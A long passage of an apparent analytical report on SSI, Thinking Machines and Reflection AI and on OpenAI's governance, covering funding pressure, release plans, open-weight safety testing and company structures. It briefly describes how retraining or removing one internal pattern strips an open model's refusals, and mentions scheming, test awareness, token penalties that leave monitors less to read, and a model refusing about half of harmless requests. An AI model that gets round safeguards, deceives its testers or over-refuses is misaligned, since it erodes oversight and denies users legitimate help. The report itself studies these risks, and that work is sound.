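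Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. SSI's entire $3 billion would have paid for six or seven months of that. Sutskever replied that other companies split their research compute among many projects, and that showing a different idea works does not require the largest possible computer. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped create, ran on two graphics processors. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment.

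Sutskever's examples apply better to finding a new idea than to building a finished system. He acknowledged that much more compute helps a company that wants to build the very best system. Selling no products therefore makes the early research cheaper, but it leaves the company without income when the work becomes expensive. Asked how SSI would make money, he said the company was concentrating on research and the answer would "reveal itself".

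Sutskever also forecast that an AI able to learn as well as a person, and to become superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away. If SSI had to make $8 billion last five years, it could spend about $133 million a month, which is less than Reflection AI's rent at one data centre. If the money had to last 20 years, it could spend $33 million a month. Unless superintelligence arrives near the early end of his range, SSI will probably need more money from investors, or something to sell. FutureSearch's median forecast that SSI will have raised $12.5 billion by the end of 2028 also implies another large round before the product exists.

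### Why SSI might release something earlier

Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence without releasing anything on the way. "Maybe," Sutskever said. He still saw the appeal of staying out of the market until SSI was ready, because companies in the market join a "rat race" and have to make difficult trade-offs.

But he gave two reasons why the plan might change. The first was practical: superintelligence might take a long time to build. He did not mention money here, though a company that waits 20 years for its only product would presumably want some income. The second was that people need to see powerful AI to understand it. He argued that reading an essay about what such a system could do is no substitute for watching it, and that even most people who work on AI cannot really imagine what is coming. Over the previous year he had come to think it more important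 to release AI in stages and ahead of time, and he said this might affect SSI's plans.

Patel also argued for early release on the grounds that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. Sutskever said he would release even a superintelligence gradually, so the open question was what SSI would release first.

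Sutskever softened his position in this interview eight months before Nvidia invested in July 2026. FutureSearch misdates the interview to the month of the investment, which makes it look as if he changed his position when the money arrived. The correct date doesn't rule out pressure from earlier investors, but his stated reason, which he argued at some length, concerned public understanding. A public demonstration would serve that purpose and also please investors who wanted to see progress, so outsiders could not infer the motive from a release alone.

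Sutskever's idea of the product makes testing harder. He compared it to a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. Release would involve a period of trial and error. Patel pointed out that if many copies learned different jobs and then pooled what they had learned, the combined model could become superintelligent without anyone improving its software. Tests before release would not cover what the system learned afterwards, so SSI would have to keep testing it as it learned and be able to stop it. Sutskever did not describe how SSI would do either.

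### What Sutskever has said about alignment

Sutskever thinks a safe superintelligence should care about sentient life, meaning all beings that can feel. He thinks such an AI may be easier to build than one that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. He suggested that empathy, including empathy for animals, arises because people seem to understand others with the same mental processes they use to understand themselves. An AI might come to care about other beings in a similar way.

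Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so an AI that cared about sentient life might give humans little weight. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best one. He wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider when the time came. He also thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help, but was not sure how to do it.

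Sutskever also suggested that some of the main difficulties in alignment, such as an AI's fragile grasp of human values, may be cases of unreliable generalisation. Generalisation is the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations, and people do it far more reliably than current models. If Sutskever is right, research that makes a model learn better could also make it safer, which would justify SSI's plan to pursue safety and capability together.

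A model that generalises well from the wrong values would pursue them competently in situations its developers never tested. Better generalisation would help only if the developers had also given the model the right values or a dependable way to learn them. Sutskever described the effect of much better generalisation on alignment as an open question. When Patel asked how to achieve better generalisation, Sutskever said he had opinions but that circumstances made them hard to discuss.

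Sutskever said SSI had a different technical approach from other companies and some promising ideas that it still needed to investigate. He expected all the companies to agree eventually on roughly the same alignment strategy, and to become "much more paranoid" about safety once AI started to feel powerful.

### What Nvidia gave and what it got

Eight months later, on 27 July 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced the deal to give SSI ten times as much compute within a year. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," SSI wrote in a post that Dina quotes.

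In return for money and processors, Nvidia got shares in SSI and a look at its secret research. Nvidia said the two companies would also work together on its current and future computing systems, drawing on SSI's ideas about where AI is heading. Nvidia has also invested in Thinking Machines, Reflection AI and Ineffable Intelligence, and neither Nvidia nor SSI has explained what stops Nvidia from using SSI's secrets to help those companies.

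Outsiders might take Nvidia's decision to invest as a sign that SSI's research is good, since Nvidia employs people who could judge it and presumably did not spend billions of dollars carelessly. But Nvidia may have had another reason to invest, as Globes wrote that SSI would probably repay the money by buying Nvidia's processors. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia had credited SSI with significant research milestones, but the joint announcement mentions none. It also mentions no safety test that SSI had passed or must pass before using the new processors.

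The deal also weakens the claim that SSI is safe from financial pressure. Another FutureSearch forecast, *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), argues that about $8 billion gives the company an enormous runway and protects its research from short-term demands. That was true of a small team with modest computing needs. But if SSI had been spending $20 million a month on compute, and ten times as much compute cost ten times as much, it would then pay $200 million a month, and Nvidia's $5 billion would last 25 months. The real increase may be smaller, because newer processors do more work for the money, and nobody outside the company knows the starting figure. Even so, SSI could no longer rely on a small payroll to make its cash last.

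### A call for tools to slow AI development

The day after the Nvidia announcement, Sutskever's name appeared on *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by more than a thousand employees of AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, prints the full text in *Import AI 467* and lists the chief executives of SSI and Anthropic among the signatories.

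Sutskever's signature is consistent with his remark to Patel that it would be nice to have some agreement to restrain extremely powerful AI. It does not directly conflict with buying ten times the compute, because the signatories asked for tools that would make a joint slowdown possible and did not promise to slow down themselves.

SSI's promise fits poorly with the founding statement. The signatories wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, with no exception for companies without products. SSI can ignore a rival's new chatbot more easily than a company that sells one. But a rival about to build superintelligence first would be much harder to ignore, and having no customers would not help.

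### The launch that investors expected in August 2026

The main evidence that investors are pressing SSI comes from the same summer. Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management had invested in SSI, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the company planned to launch its first model in August. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, dates the remark to early August, while FutureSearch dates it to July.

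On 25 August, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, wrote that he had just got access to a new model and that its release would be the most important of the year. He did not name the developer. Later that day Andrew Curran, who follows AI news, repeated an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after training ends. People connected these hints to SSI, which said nothing.

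Globes added the next day that some of SSI's investors were "estimated" to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, but did not say who had made the estimate or which investors were meant. It also described an apparent technical breakthrough, in which the model would update its own weights (its internal numbers) while reading a document. Other models keep new information only for the length of a conversation. Unnamed experts thought SSI had found a way to do this without the model losing its safety restraints, although the article said it was far from certain that SSI had built a safer model.

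These claims about the technology are rumours. Sutskever had discussed continual learning publicly the previous November, so someone without inside knowledge might have guessed the same description of SSI's release. If the rumours are right, the testing problem becomes more pressing, because a model that changes its own weights may come to differ from the version SSI tested.

SSI released no model in August, and more rumours in October again passed without a launch. By 26 November it had released no model, product, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026), and no launch came to light in the first days of December. In August, FutureSearch gave SSI a 38% chance of showing the public something before the end of the year. It has since cut that to 3%.

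This episode supports few conclusions about pressure. Baker may have known a real date, in which case SSI had told at least one investor what to expect and when, as a company with an ordinary roadmap would. He may also have misunderstood, or been too optimistic about a company whose shares his firm owns. The Globes report is plausible, since investors commonly want to see progress, but its estimate has no source and is therefore weak evidence. Nvidia, which Globes names among SSI's backers, had invested only a month earlier, after seeing the research. FutureSearch lists "growing investor pressure" on one page as a reason to expect a release by 2028, but argues on another that SSI's money shields it from such pressure.

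If SSI did intend to launch in August, it let the date pass without any known penalty. That would be an encouraging sign that the company can miss a date its investors expected. But nobody outside the company knows the reason for the delay. It would be evidence of safety work only if SSI had found a safety problem, and the company may instead have been disappointed by the model's abilities or decided to wait for the new processors.

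### What outsiders can know about its safety work

SSI's website has the founding statement and a page of updates on funding, leadership and compute. The company has not published a safety framework, test results or the share of its compute that goes to safety research. Outsiders also know little about who works there. FutureSearch could publicly verify only two people at SSI as former senior staff of the three largest AI laboratories. Rules that depend on a company's revenue or a model's release may not require SSI to disclose more.

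There is good evidence that SSI intends to do safety research. Sutskever headed a safety team before he founded the company, has thought about what an aligned AI should value, and has a reason to believe that one line of research could improve both safety and capability. There is no public evidence of results, however, and SSI's secrecy limits how much good any results could do, because other companies cannot use a method that SSI keeps to itself. Conjecture's method for finding features inside neural networks, for example, spread because its researchers published it. Sutskever expects competing laboratories to start talking to one another about safety as AI becomes more powerful, but SSI has not yet published anything that would help them.

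Even less is known about SSI's testing. SSI has no public launch date to rush it, which is an advantage over start-ups that release models. But ten times the compute should let it train far more capable systems, some of which could be dangerous while still inside the company. SSI may test them thoroughly, but no outside evaluator has reported seeing such tests. Nvidia, the only outsider known to have looked closely at the research, has a commercial interest in SSI because it sells the company processors.

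SSI's ability to delay selling a product is the best-supported part of its promise. It has gone 29 months without a release, refused to sell itself to Meta and apparently let an expected launch date go by, and it probably still has several billion dollars. There is no comparable evidence that anyone at SSI would stop a training run, or could overrule Sutskever if he wanted to continue one. A company can wait a long time to release a product while building it as fast as it can, and SSI's founding statement promised to do both.

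A technical report could answer some of these questions without SSI releasing a model. FutureSearch considers a research paper or demonstration the most likely form for SSI's first release, with a 30% chance by the end of 2028. It gives a 40% chance that SSI will have released nothing by then.

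## Safety testing at two start-ups that release models

Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI both released open weights in 2026. They had to finish their most important tests before release because they could not recall a model once people had downloaded it. SSI can withhold a model for as long as its funding lasts.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that others can also retrain an open-weight model to get round its safeguards. Doing so takes little skill or money, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, already offers thousands of versions without guardrails. Testers therefore need to know both whether an open-weight model refuses harmful requests and what it could do for someone who has trained it to stop refusing.

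### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. After both releases, the company described its testing in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

Thinking Machines' own staff tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could use that knowledge. They also asked the models directly for harmful content and gave them harmful tasks to carry out as AI agents. In another test, they paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The company says the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

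Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make it break Thinking Machines' rules for its behaviour.
- Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including in conversations about suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tested whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks.
- Apollo Research, which two former Conjecture researchers helped to start, looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

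Thinking Machines says these testers found no ability in Inkling that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models. Where safeguards mattered more than abilities, they did not find Inkling's safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. The company gives no figures from any of the four testers.

Finally, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, as an attacker might, then repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no new help with such tasks and performed about as well as existing open models.

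This test is the most relevant to an open release, but it may understate the worst case. The company describes training that made the models more willing to help, but an attacker could also try to make them more skilled. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in a 2025 study, which Thinking Machines cites, by training an open model to get better at biology and hacking tasks.

### The published scores

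Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) contain the most detailed safety results. A model card is a developer's summary of how it built and tested a model. Both cards report scores on two public benchmarks, FORTRESS and StrongREJECT. FORTRESS, which Scale AI built, contains harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards, and similar but harmless requests to test whether the model refuses too much. StrongREJECT also tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Higher scores are better in every column.

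| Model and developer | Weights | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines) | Open | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
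| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

These models score almost the same on StrongREJECT. On the harmful FORTRESS requests, Inkling did slightly better than every other open model in its model card, though its score suggests that it still complied with roughly a fifth of them. Claude Fable 5 resisted far more of the harmful requests but apparently also refused almost half of the harmless ones.

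However, both benchmarks measure refusals, and Thinking Machines says that an open-weight release cannot rely on refusals as a lasting safeguard. The results on weapons, hacking and loss of control matter more for an open release, but neither card gives any figures for them. For loss of control, the company reports only that both models were "materially below frontier capabilities". Outsiders can therefore check the refusal scores but not these other results.

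According to the cards, both models sometimes comply with harmful requests that a user words indirectly or presents as role-play. Thinking Machines says this is typical of open-weight models and advises businesses to add filters, such as Llama Guard, that check a model's inputs and outputs. These filters can protect the customers of businesses that use them, but a criminal running a private copy of the model would leave them out.

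The day after the launch, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that the model card was "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs". The card linked to an even shorter document about the training data, which contained almost nothing of interest. A short card does not mean that the company did little testing, and *A Safe Path to Open Weights* later described more of it. But that account appeared after people could already download Inkling, too late for critics to use it to persuade the company to delay the release.

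### Why Inkling-Small came out later

Thinking Machines announced Inkling-Small along with Inkling but did not release its weights until 15 days later. Willison reported that the smaller model was still being tested and that the company would release it "once that work is complete". He did not say what kind of testing this was. It could have included safety tests, since the company ran them on both models, but developers also test a model's performance and check that it runs properly on different hardware, and nothing published establishes that safety was the reason for the delay.

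Thinking Machines promised to release the smaller model's weights when testing was finished and gave no date, so its testers could find a problem without making the company miss a deadline. The company already had Inkling to show customers and investors, which made the delay easier to accept.

Inkling-Small needed its own tests. It resisted fewer of the harmful FORTRESS requests than Inkling but did better on several tests of ability. It solved 80.2% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with Inkling's 77.6%. It is also easier to run, since its most compact form can run on one Nvidia B300 processor, while Inkling needs four.

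### The "no added risk" standard

Thinking Machines released both models because it concluded they were unlikely to add "material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose". Releasing a model could help researchers and businesses, and withholding it protects few people if criminals can already download an equally capable one.

The conclusion is plausible for Inkling. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was already available for download and beat Inkling on difficult coding tests. It scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests AI agents on a computer's command line, while Inkling scored 63.8%. These results make it less likely that Inkling gave attackers something new, although the tests do not measure hacking ability directly.

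However, every release changes what counts as existing risk. Suppose laboratories treat a 5% increase in some dangerous ability as immaterial. If 15 laboratories in turn each release a model 5% more capable than the last, every release meets the standard. But the final model is about twice as capable as the best one available at the start, even though nobody decided that doubling the ability was safe.

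*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies the same problem in companies' published policies, several of which measure risk relative to competitors. This could let standards weaken collectively over time. No shared rule prevents this. As Transformer points out, each developer decides for itself whether to release an open-weight model.

New models join the comparison quickly. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Reflection AI included Inkling in a chart of rival models when it previewed Beam, less than three months after Inkling's release. The chart compared performance and efficiency, so it does not show that Reflection used Inkling to justify releasing Beam, but a laboratory could now cite Inkling to justify a release.

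Thinking Machines recognises some of the standard's limits. It calls a finding that a model is no more dangerous than others "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use. That question matters especially for Inkling-Small, because more people can afford to run it. But the company reached the same conclusion about both models in almost the same words, and did not explain how much weight it gave to Inkling-Small's lower hardware needs.

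A fixed limit would avoid the gradual drift. For example, a company could decide in advance not to release any model that gives a novice a certain amount of help with a biological weapon, whatever its rivals have released. This limit is harder to defend once a rival has crossed it, because one company's restraint then achieves little. But the company would still have to say that the overall risk had become too high, and a comparison with rivals never requires that.

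Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier, and it has promised a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping a release. It also describes releasing stronger models in stages. Defenders would get access first, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their systems. The public would then use the model on monitored servers before anyone could download it, which would give the company a chance to halt the release. The company did not stage Inkling's public release this way. By the day after the launch, both the weights and access through the company's servers were available.

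### What is known about Beam's safety tests

Reflection AI previewed Beam on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the company was offering an alternative for companies and governments that cannot or will not use Chinese models.

In *Member of Technical Staff*, a job advertisement for a safety researcher, Reflection AI says it has published an Open Safety Framework and a Beam Safety Technical Report. The advertisement describes the work in some detail but gives no test results. Deutscher (2026) describes the release of the weights in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* but does not mention any safety tests beforehand. Reflection may still have run them, since news reports on new models often concentrate on performance.

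The advertisement suggests that Reflection had built a fairly broad testing programme. It refers to an existing set of tests, Iris Safety Evaluations, that covers more than 15 kinds of harm, including self-harm, fraud and cyberattacks. It also mentions a partnership in which Andon Labs has Beam run a real business to show how the model behaves outside an artificial test.

Most of the advertisement describes what the new employee will do, which is weaker evidence. The duties include testing whether models can help with weapons or lead to loss of control, arranging for outside evaluators and government institutes to test models before release, and running trials with people to measure how much a model helps them with dangerous tasks. The employee will also check that safeguards still work in compressed versions of a model. Reflection released several such versions of Beam, according to Deutscher,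 but it is unclear from the advertisement whether anyone checked their safeguards first.

Testers at Reflection may have some power to delay a model. An earlier advertisement for a safety lead, reproduced on the careers site Teal, calls the post a "critical gatekeeper" for open-weight releases. The lead would confirm that every release met the company's risk thresholds before it went out. However, a job description is not enough to establish whether the chief executive may overrule the lead, and Reflection's thresholds could depend on what rivals have released.

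The advertisement gives no date for Reflection's framework or safety report. If Reflection published the report only after releasing the weights, outsiders could not have examined the results while the company could still decide against the release.

Reflection finished Beam months after its original target but sooner than forecasters expected. According to FutureSearch, the company had first aimed to release its main model in early 2026. After that target slipped, FutureSearch estimated a one in ten chance of release by 15 October 2026 and a median release date of 25 January 2027. Reflection was paying $150 million a month for compute, which gave it good reason to hurry, but the dates alone do not show whether it reduced the time it spent on safety tests.

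The danger from Beam itself may be modest, because stronger models were already available. FutureSearch reports that Beam scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis index, ranking 11th of the 12 open-weight models listed there. Deutscher describes it more favourably, as one of the most advanced open models and close to much larger ones on some tests. If Reflection's next model is much more capable, these gaps in public information will matter more.

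### How the products set the safety agenda

Thinking Machines wants customers to adapt Inkling with Tinker, its paid service for customising models. Much of its safety thinking therefore concerns what happens when people retrain a model. It presents Tinker as a safer stage between ordinary access and open weights, because customers can adapt a model while it stays on the company's servers. This lets the company monitor customers and withdraw their access.

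This is a sensible safety argument that also favours the company's main product. In the two-task model, safety and commercial work help each other in this case. But the overlap gives Thinking Machines less reason to study problems that Tinker cannot solve, such as dangerous behaviour in a model that only its own staff use.

The safety questions facing Reflection changed when its business plan did. According to Turing Post, Lightspeed, one of its investors, described it in March 2025 as a company that would automate coding, and did not mention openness. By October 2025 Reflection was presenting itself as a developer of open models. Its chief executive now argues that customers can own intelligence only "if it's open", according to *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026). Releasing weights gives Reflection far more reason to study how attackers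 strip the safeguards from downloaded models than it would have had if it had kept its coding agent on its own servers.

Reflection also sells security tools. In November it launched a Trusted Access Program with Laser, a tool that uses AI agents to search a customer's systems for weaknesses, according to Dynamic Business' *Reflection AI launches autonomous penetration testing tool*. Only vetted security teams may use it, and only for defence. The job advertisement includes such tools in the safety researcher's work. They can make the world safer, but because they are also products, a growing safety budget at Reflection could mean more product development as well as research.

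A commercial goal can make safety work harder too. Beam's main selling point is that it finishes tasks with fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to Marshall, Reflection penalised the model for using unnecessary tokens. The company's technology chief, Ioannis Antonoglou, says that when developers do this carelessly, the model learns "to not solve the task", because giving up is the shortest answer. Reflection says it avoided this by training the model on more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks, using 10,500 Nvidia processors.

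The penalty may also make models harder to monitor, because people checking for deception or sabotage have less to read when a model writes down less of its reasoning. Marshall's interview with Antonoglou does not settle whether this happens. In its advertisement, Reflection lists this kind of monitoring among the problems it wants to study. The company has a stronger commercial reason to keep answers short than to find out how much oversight it loses by doing so.

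### Research that serves no launch

Both companies had to test their models because they were about to release them. A launch gives testing a deadline and a budget, and gives managers a reason to ask about the results. Long-term research has none of these, and it has produced much less at both companies.

In its clearest long-term project, Thinking Machines is studying whether a model can be generally intelligent without certain dangerous abilities. The company suspects that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents, such as laboratory protocols, and that a model cannot easily work it out by reasoning. If so, leaving those documents out of the training data could make the model safer without much harm to its other abilities. This would suit models with open weights, because training a model to stop refusing would not by itself give an attacker knowledge the model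 never had.

The evidence on data filtering so far comes mainly from other organisations. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), whom Thinking Machines cites, found that models trained on filtered data resisted lengthy attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, but could still use it when it was in the prompt. Thinking Machines accepts that a stronger model might work out the missing facts, and that dangerous and ordinary knowledge may be too mixed to separate. It has not said whether it filtered Inkling's data in this way, and states in the model card only that its data processing "may include" filtering for safety or other purposes.

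This research has a deadline because developers have to choose a model's training data before they train it. Thinking Machines expects Nvidia's next processors from early 2027, and if it starts a large training run then, any method that isn't ready will have to wait for a later model. Pressure to use the expensive processors immediately could therefore leave that model without a safeguard that the company cannot add after training.

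Thinking Machines has also promised grants for outside researchers who want to strengthen defences against misuse. The grants are not tied to a particular launch, but the company calls them Tinker safety grants and encourages applicants to use its platform, so the grants may also bring it users. It is also hiring for its safety team, but does not give the team's size or budget.

Reflection's plans are broader but just as hard to assess. Its safety researcher would study how to make safeguards survive retraining and whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and would publish the results. None of this has to be finished before a particular launch, but the advertised job also includes testing models before release and running safeguards for customers. A researcher with all three duties will probably put off the long-term work when a launch approaches.

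Another Reflection vacancy, from May 2026, was for someone to manage model evaluations and safety. Reflection AI's *Research Program Manager* (2026) described the company's programme managers as people who "accelerate the pace of frontier model development". That appears to be a general description of the job, and a good manager could speed up safety tests too, but the person who organises the tests would still have an explicit duty to help the company move faster.

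Releasing open weights may be the largest contribution either company makes to long-term safety research. When it announced its $2 billion round, Reflection AI argued that openness lets more people take part in such research. Thinking Machines cites two discoveries that researchers made because they could examine open models directly. Training a model to refuse often changes little more than the first few words of its answers, and removing a single pattern from a model's internal activity can stop it from refusing.

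That last discovery taught safety researchers how weak refusals are, but it also gave people an easy way to make the uncensored models that now circulate on Hugging Face. Outsiders' research also cannot replace work inside the company, because outsiders cannot change how the next model is trained or delay its release.

### Departures from Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines lost several of its founders before it released a model. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI, and Soumith Chintala took over Zoph's job. According to the Russian site rb.ru, a third of the team had left by November.

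At OpenAI, Zoph had led post-training, the stage in which developers teach a trained network how to answer people and what to refuse. When he left Mira Murati's company, it lost someone with experience directly relevant to Tinker and to Inkling's safeguards. The company still arranged outside tests of Inkling and released it six months later. Murati, who reportedly has unusual voting power, remained in charge, and the company still planned to build models that customers can adapt.

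Long-term research is probably more vulnerable to staff departures than pre-launch testing is. If its testers leave before a launch, Thinking Machines can hire organisations like FAR.AI and Apollo Research to do some of the work. It would be much harder to replace a small group that had spent a year learning how to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and no customer would be waiting for the result.

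## Company structures meant to protect safety work from investors

Founders who fear that investors will crowd out safety research can try to prevent it through the company's legal structure, which determines who appoints the directors, whose interests the directors must serve and who can sue them if they don't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI have all changed or dropped their original structures. Discovery Loop and Thinking Machines use parts of the same designs.

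### What the directors of a public benefit corporation owe

The simplest of these designs is the public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh shareholders' returns, the stated public purpose, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's stated purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

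Delaware, where most such companies register, gives directors a lot of freedom to strike the balance. A court will normally accept their decision if they were well informed, had no personal stake in it and chose something a sensible person could approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A person harmed by an unsafe model cannot use this rule.

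Only the investors can enforce the company's public purpose, although that purpose is supposed to limit their influence. They can also vote to abandon it, by a simple majority unless the charter requires more. The structure legally protects a board that chooses an expensive delay for safety, but a board that prefers to launch on time faces little risk in doing so.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board and capped profits

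OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no shareholders. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

The cap probably did little to reduce everyday pressure from investors. An investor whose $10 million has grown to $300 million is still far below the limit, and gains as much from the next successful product as an investor in any other company. The cap was a plan for sharing the wealth from very powerful AI, and it gave investors no reason to be patient before they reached it.

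The nonprofit's control of the business looked like much stronger protection. Its directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. The directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and OpenAI warned investors that this duty came before any obligation to them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could enforce the duty.

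On 17 November 2023, four of the directors, including Sutskever, used their power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. No investor could outvote them, but Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a valuation of $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

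Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its main supplier of compute, so it could have given staff who left both salaries and processors. This meant it could make the directors' decision unworkable without a seat on the board. But the employees influenced the outcome more than any investor did, and many of them held shares that gave them a financial interest in it too.

Accounts differ on whether safety concerns led OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The episode is a better test of whether a board can overrule a chief executive whom the staff and the main supplier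 both support than of whether it can stop an unsafe launch.

### The promise of 20% of compute

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. It made the team an unusually specific promise to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years.

Even if OpenAI had fully kept this promise, the team's share of compute would have shrunk as the company added more. For example, if OpenAI's compute had grown from 100 units in July 2023 to 400 two years later, the team's 20 units would have fallen from 20% of the total to 5%.

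The team reportedly never got that much. In May 2024 Fortune, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources who knew how the team worked, reported that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. OpenAI has never published figures that would settle the matter, but Leike's account supports the Fortune report.

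No investor is known to have asked OpenAI to withhold the 20% of compute it had promised for safety work. Leike's complaint was about products, which needed the same processors. Nobody outside management had a right to that compute, and there is no sign that the nonprofit's directors tried to enforce the promise, although one would expect them to protect such a promise.

### Funding that depended on a new structure

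When OpenAI needed much more money, investors asked it to change its structure. In October 2024 they put in $6.6 billion, reportedly with the right to ask for the money back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company within two years. In spring 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

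OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have stopped the nonprofit from overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Charities and former OpenAI employees asked the two attorneys general to block the plan, Fortune (2025) reported in May, when OpenAI gave up that part of it. Altman said then that raising money would "maybe be easier" as a fully normal company, but that OpenAI's mission ruled this out.

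The final version of OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls. The foundation appoints the corporation's directors. Ordinary shares replaced those with capped returns. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that the foundation kept about 26% of the shares and Microsoft held 27%. SoftBank paid the rest of its investment by the end of the year.

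Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, counted 20 concessions that the two attorneys general obtained before agreeing not to object (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). The group considers the most important to be a requirement that directors put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. Delaware's attorney general had focused on this point, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. A safety committee at the foundation can also halt the release of a model.

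This duty is stricter on safety decisions than the normal one for a public benefit corporation. OpenAI made its written commitments to public officials, so enforcement does not depend on shareholders. The campaigners still thought the outcome conflicted with OpenAI's charitable purpose, but considered it much better than the original proposal.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed, so it hardly answers his criticism. The foundation also has a financial reason to want growth. Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reports that the foundation promised $25 billion for work on health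 and AI risks. Its ability to give away such sums depends on the value of its shares.

OpenAI's restructuring is the best-documented case of investors' money changing a structure meant to restrain investors. The investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on returns, and they got them two months before SoftBank's deadline. They went ahead even though the nonprofit stayed in control, which suggests that they cared more about their returns than about who appointed the directors. Officials who could block the deal preserved the nonprofit's role, which OpenAI might otherwise have removed.

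### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, sued to undo this. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning the charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to the foundation, both men removed and the for-profit company dismantled, according to Ruwitch (2026).

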